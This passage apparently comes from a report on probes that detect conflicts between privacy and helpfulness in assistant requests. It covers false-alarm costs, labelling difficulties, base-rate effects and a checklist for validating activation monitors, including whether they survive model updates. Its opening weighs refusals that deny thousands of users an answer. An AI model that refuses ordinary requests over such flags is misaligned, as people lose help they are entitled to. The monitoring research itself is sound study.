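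How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it makes the assistant refuse, 4,975 people in the first example lose an answer to protect the people affected in 450 cases. If it only makes the assistant reason for longer, as in *PrivGate*, most of those 4,975 people would notice only a short delay.

### Why conflicts are hard to label

These calculations all assume that someone knows which requests contain a conflict. Even labels for harm are imperfect. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label many of their prompts, but still suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results. Researchers also have to define a property before they can probe for it, as Belinkov notes, and defining a conflict involves moral judgement.

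Someone labelling the manager's question must decide whether Dana's privacy is at stake, whether answering would help the manager, and whether protecting Dana's privacy conflicts with helping the manager. If two people agree on each of these 90% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they agree on all three only 73% of the time. The last judgement is the hardest because it depends on which answers the labeller can think of. A labeller who considers only full disclosure and refusal will see a serious conflict, but one who thinks of replying "on leave until Thursday" may see almost none.

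People can also agree on what the assistant should do but disagree about whether there is a conflict. One person may think the manager's needs don't count at all because the note is confidential. Another may give those needs real weight but think Dana's privacy outweighs them. Both would withhold the diagnosis, but only the second would call the request a conflict. A label based on the best answer would not capture this difference.

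When conflicts are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can make most of the conflict labels wrong. Suppose 500 of 100,000 requests contain a real conflict, and labellers recognise all of them but wrongly mark 1% of the other requests. They would then mark 995 requests that contain no conflict, so two-thirds of the examples labelled as conflicts would be mistakes. A probe could match these labels closely and still be a poor detector of conflicts.

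Using only examples that everyone agrees on would give cleaner labels but remove the cases a detector most needs to handle. A better approach would be to have several people make each of the three judgements separately, and to record the share who gave each answer. If six people out of ten think no good compromise exists, the probe could learn to predict 0.6. Researchers could also build some examples so that the label follows from stated facts, as Sadhu and colleagues did by comparing numbers with a rule. Such examples show whether a probe can combine a norm with a request, but they leave out cases where people disagree about the norm itself.

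### Checks for a conflict detector

Before relying on a probe to detect conflicts between privacy and helpfulness, a developer should check that it does the following:

- It beats text-only baselines on the same examples. These should include a language model that reads the request, since a word counter like the one in Che and Wu's experiments is too easy to beat.
- It still works when the conflicts and the other requests are equally difficult, for example when the model answers factual questions about both equally well.
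- It separates requests in a crossed design, where each privacy norm and each question appears equally often with and without a conflict.
- It gives the same reading when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and a different one when a small change in wording removes the conflict.
- It works on whole topics and datasets that played no part in training, and on long prompts, role-play and conversations with many turns.
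- It catches enough conflicts at a false-alarm rate that users could tolerate, with a threshold chosen in advance and a realistic share of conflicts.
- It predicts the judgements of several people, including how much they disagree.
- It passes these tests again after each update to the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier work had not systematically tested whether a fixed probe stays reliable after routine updates.
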